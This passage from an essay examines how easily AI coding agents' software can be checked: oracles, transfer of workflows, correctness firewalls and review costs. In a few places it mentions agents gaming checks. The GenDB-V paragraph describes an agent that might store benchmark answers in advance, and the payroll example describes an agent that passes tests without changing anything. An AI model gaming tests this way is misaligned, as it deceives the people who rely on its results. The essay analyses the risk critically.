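4. The result of the check closely follows the real quality.
5. The check can rank solutions, not only pass or fail them.

A sorting function easily has the first four. The rainfall forecast has several of them too, because a computer can quickly score and rank thousands of forecasting programs on past weather. But it is weak on the fourth, because a program with a small error in its humidity units may score about as well as a correct one.

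This is because reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt. If the law holds within software, agents will make more mistakes in programs where checks catch fewer of them, and the two effects multiply. Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake in 5% of changes to an easily checked program, and the checks catch 90% of those mistakes. In a program that is harder to check, it makes a serious mistake in 20% of changes, and the checks catch only 50%. The agent errs four times as often on the second program, but 20 times as many defects get past the checks (10% of changes instead of 0.5%).

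The successes fit the law well. Agents did very good work when they could compare their results with GCC's, copy an old program or check their work with a proof checker. Wang and colleagues summarise their work on Anthropic's website similarly: "Once Claude can measure something, it can make it faster."

A good measure of success doesn't guarantee that an agent will succeed. GDELT Project's *Agentic AI At Scale* describes an attempt to speed up searches in a very large database, where each idea could be tested by timing the searches. Days of work with Google's Gemini 3.1 and 3.5 produced no improvement in one type of query. Engineers from the database's team then suggested changing a single instruction, which made most of those queries fast enough for interactive use. This doesn't refute the law, which is about training. People also seem to have run the model's suggestions and returned the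 results, so the feedback was slow.

Skill can also carry over from one task to another. According to Woolf, developers train models mainly on pass-or-fail programming problems and generally not on making code faster, yet each major release since Opus 4.5 has been better at making code faster. Companies don't publish their full training tasks, so this is partly a guess. If it is right, an agent may be good at invoicing software because it was trained on other software that was easier to check. A company could then have a skilled agent but poor checks for its own invoicing rules.

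Wei's main evidence is that AI systems have solved most proposed benchmarks, and that those benchmarks are easy to verify. But Wei also points out that almost all popular benchmarks are easy to verify, so there are few hard-to-verify ones to compare them with. Scientific code should provide a comparison, and agents do score lower on it. However, Xu and colleagues chose unusually hard tasks, and most of the failures they classified didn't come mainly from scientific mistakes. Wei's law explains well where agents do best, but there isn't yet a fair test of whether they are less skilled on software that is hard to check.

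One of Wei's examples also shows how easily people overestimate how much a check covers. Wei writes that any layperson can quickly verify that a website such as Instagram is working. A layperson can see that the wholesaler's invoice page loads and shows the right invoice, but wouldn't see that every bookkeeper in the system can open it too.

### The argument for transfer

People who want to use a successful workflow on new software often rely on an argument like this:

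1. The workflow produced good software there because it had a good oracle.
2. This software has a good oracle too.
3. So the workflow should produce good software here.

The first premise is only partly true of the cases in the table. The compiler project needed a better model as well as a good oracle, because Carlini's earlier attempt with Opus 4.5 fell well short. The models had also learned from existing compilers, an advantage few other kinds of software have. Even then, Carlini warned in the account for Anthropic that people easily assume the job is done when the tests pass, when it rarely is.

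*Coding Agents Are Outliers* criticises the same kind of argument when it is applied across professions. Programmers get immediate feedback and have written down much of what they know, whereas a lawyer may wait years to learn whether advice was good, and much of what experts in other fields know is unwritten. The essay's contrast relies on the claim that code either works or doesn't. Moonwell's contract worked in the sense that it ran exactly as written, yet it valued a $2,200 token at $1.12. The essay's warning therefore also applies between kinds of software.

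The second premise usually needs more scrutiny. Before accepting it, a team should be able to answer these questions:

- **Does the oracle cover everything users rely on?** Even "saved" has several meanings. As shayon.dev's *Every fast write moves work somewhere else* (2026) explains, data held in memory can vanish in a crash, data on a local disk survives the crash but not the loss of the disk, and copies on several machines survive more. A test has to cover the meaning that users need.
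- **Does success on tested inputs carry over to others?** *Demonstrating GenDB* (2026) describes agents that built a fast database engine for $14 in 91 minutes, and acknowledges that matching answers on some databases don't prove that the answers match on all of them. Speed carries over even less reliably. In *The benchmarkpocalypse*, Luu's text-search engine was 1.4 times as fast as a leading library on the benchmark it had practised on, but ten times slower in some cases on another.
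- **Do the expected answers come from somewhere other than the agent?** If the agent wrote both the code and the tests, they may share a misunderstanding.
- **Does the oracle catch planted faults**, including the kind that would do the most harm?
- **Will it still work after release?** Ladybird will eventually retire the old program it compares against, and a price feed can go wrong long after its tests have passed.

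A workflow may not transfer even between two tasks on the same program. Suppose a payroll company has agents move its software to a new language. The tests check that the new version produces the same payslips as the old one, to the cent, for every employee last year. This works well, so the company uses the same agents and tests to add next year's tax rules. The old program is now a poor check, because it calculates last year's tax. An agent could pass the tests without changing anything. To check the new rules, the company needs worked examples from the tax office or an accountant.

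### Will better agents erase the differences?

Better agents make fewer mistakes, which lowers *p* for every kind of software. The rise from one bug found by Sonnet 4.5 to 15 found by Mythos 5.2 suggests that they also build better checks and are better at inferring unwritten rules. McCarthy traces StrongDM's factory to a model released in October 2024, after which long agent sessions began to accumulate correct work instead of errors. On this view, today's table will be outdated in a few years.

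This is probably right for much ordinary software. With the invented numbers above, even an agent that made no mistakes would save the shop only €4 per change to its opening-hours page, which already needed no review. But better agents could make review unnecessary for many pages that are more complicated.

But some differences would remain even with a more skilled agent. The wholesaler may not have decided whether a bookkeeper loses access immediately or at the end of the tax year, so even a perfect programmer would have to ask. A better agent still can't observe next week's rain before it falls. For the lending contract and the aircraft, the owner needs evidence that mistakes have become rare enough, and gathering it takes the same number of error-free changes or flying hours however good the agent is.

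Human review could also get worse as agents improve. In Murray's article, Catalini warns that people learn to check work by doing the junior work that AI now takes over. If fewer people learn to check, *h* will fall and *c* will rise.

### Can a project build its own checks?

A stronger objection is that how easy software is to check depends on the project, not the kind of software. A neglected compiler with no tests is hard to check, while a well-run business application may be easy. Agents have also made tests much less work to write. Luu quotes Nolan Lawson's remark that "you can choose how many bugs you want now". Wei similarly notes that preparation, such as writing an answer key, can make a task easier to verify.

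The best evidence for this comes from designs in which a mistake can't affect the result. In *Correctness Firewalls for Synthesized Database Components*, Amiri, Kraska and colleagues (2026) had agents write parts of databases behind what they call a correctness firewall. In one experiment, the agent wrote a function that finds where a value belongs in a sorted list. Suppose the database looks for 25 in the list 10, 20, 30, 40, with positions numbered from 0. If the function returns position 2, the database checks that the item before it (20) is less than 25 and that the item there (30) is not. Both are true, so it accepts the answer. If the function returns position 3, the check fails because the item before it (30) is not less than 25, and the database uses an ordinary, trusted search instead.

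A bad function can therefore slow the database down but can't make it return the wrong position. The agents' functions were up to three times faster than comparable human-designed ones, and the check never failed in the experiments. In another experiment, agents wrote a separate compression program for each file. Each program has to work only on its own file, so a single test is enough to verify it. Some of the compressed files were about a third smaller than those produced by Zstandard, a widely used compression program.

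This approach still assumes that the list is sorted and that the agent's code doesn't crash, run forever or interfere with other data. It also limits what agents can improve. Stronger guarantees can also reduce speed. *JetStream* (2026) reports that agent-written additions to existing databases made queries 584 times faster on average than DuckDB. With a machine-checked proof, the speed-up for reads was 89 times, which is still a large gain that many companies would accept.

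Whole teams can build checks too. *Five months treating bugs like patients* (Storm and Shamim, 2026) describes how the database company Cockroach Labs divided work between agents that sorted bug reports, planned repairs, wrote code and reviewed it. The agents processed more than a million lines of code in five months, and the team had to reverse only seven changes. However, the software moves data from one database to another and then compares the rows, which is an unusually direct check of correctness. The seven reversals also include only faults that someone noticed.

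But a project can only build checks for properties that somebody has thought of. RocksDB, a storage engine inside many databases, was already mature when its developers added tests for one kind of failure after a crash. *Verifying crash-recovery with lost buffered writes* (RocksDB, 2022) explains that the recovered data must not contain a "hole". For example, if a shop saves an order and then a payment, a crash may lose both or only the payment, but it must not lose the order and keep the payment. Ordinary tests of reading and writing wouldn't reveal such a hole.

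A proof doesn't remove the problem either. *Stop Handcrafting Your Engine! GenDB-V* (2026), a paper from Cornell, used machine-checked proofs to show that its engines stored data without loss. It still audited the code for violations of its rules on what agents could store, because an agent might otherwise save the answers to the benchmark's queries in advance. A proof of correctness wouldn't catch this, since the saved answers would be correct.

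The objection is therefore right that two projects of the same kind can differ greatly, and that a team can often make its software easier to verify. But the kind of software still affects how much work this takes and how far it can go. A firewall works when checking an answer is much easier than finding it. That is true of a position in a sorted list, but not of tomorrow's rainfall or a drug's unknown binding energy. A flight-control team can build better simulators, but it can't shorten a billion hours of real flying.

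### Does human code have the same problem?

People also write code that passes its tests and fails in use. Moonwell lost more in November 2025 than in the incident linked to Claude. The students in Knight and Leveson's experiment worked without AI and made the same mistakes as one another. Database companies prepared for known benchmark queries long before agents did. *The engine knew the row numbers* reports that the body in charge of one such benchmark retired it in 1999 for that reason.

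The review rule supports this objection, because none of its terms depends on who wrote the code. Two changes with the same *p*, *d*, *h*, *L* and *c* should get the same treatment. A company is inconsistent if it requires review for an agent's change to a web page but not for a programmer's equally risky change.

The numbers may differ in practice, because programmers usually understand the changes they wrote and can explain them when something breaks, so the damage is quicker to repair. Stanford Law School points out that at StrongDM nobody had read the code, written the tests or built the imitation services, so an error would be hard to trace to a responsible person. Agents also produce far more changes, which leaves reviewers less time for each one.

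Companies that use the same model can also end up with the same mistakes. If a model habitually writes faulty checks on who can see an invoice, an attacker who finds the fault in one company's software can try it on every other company that used the model. A company that estimates *L* from its own losses alone won't count the losses at those other companies.
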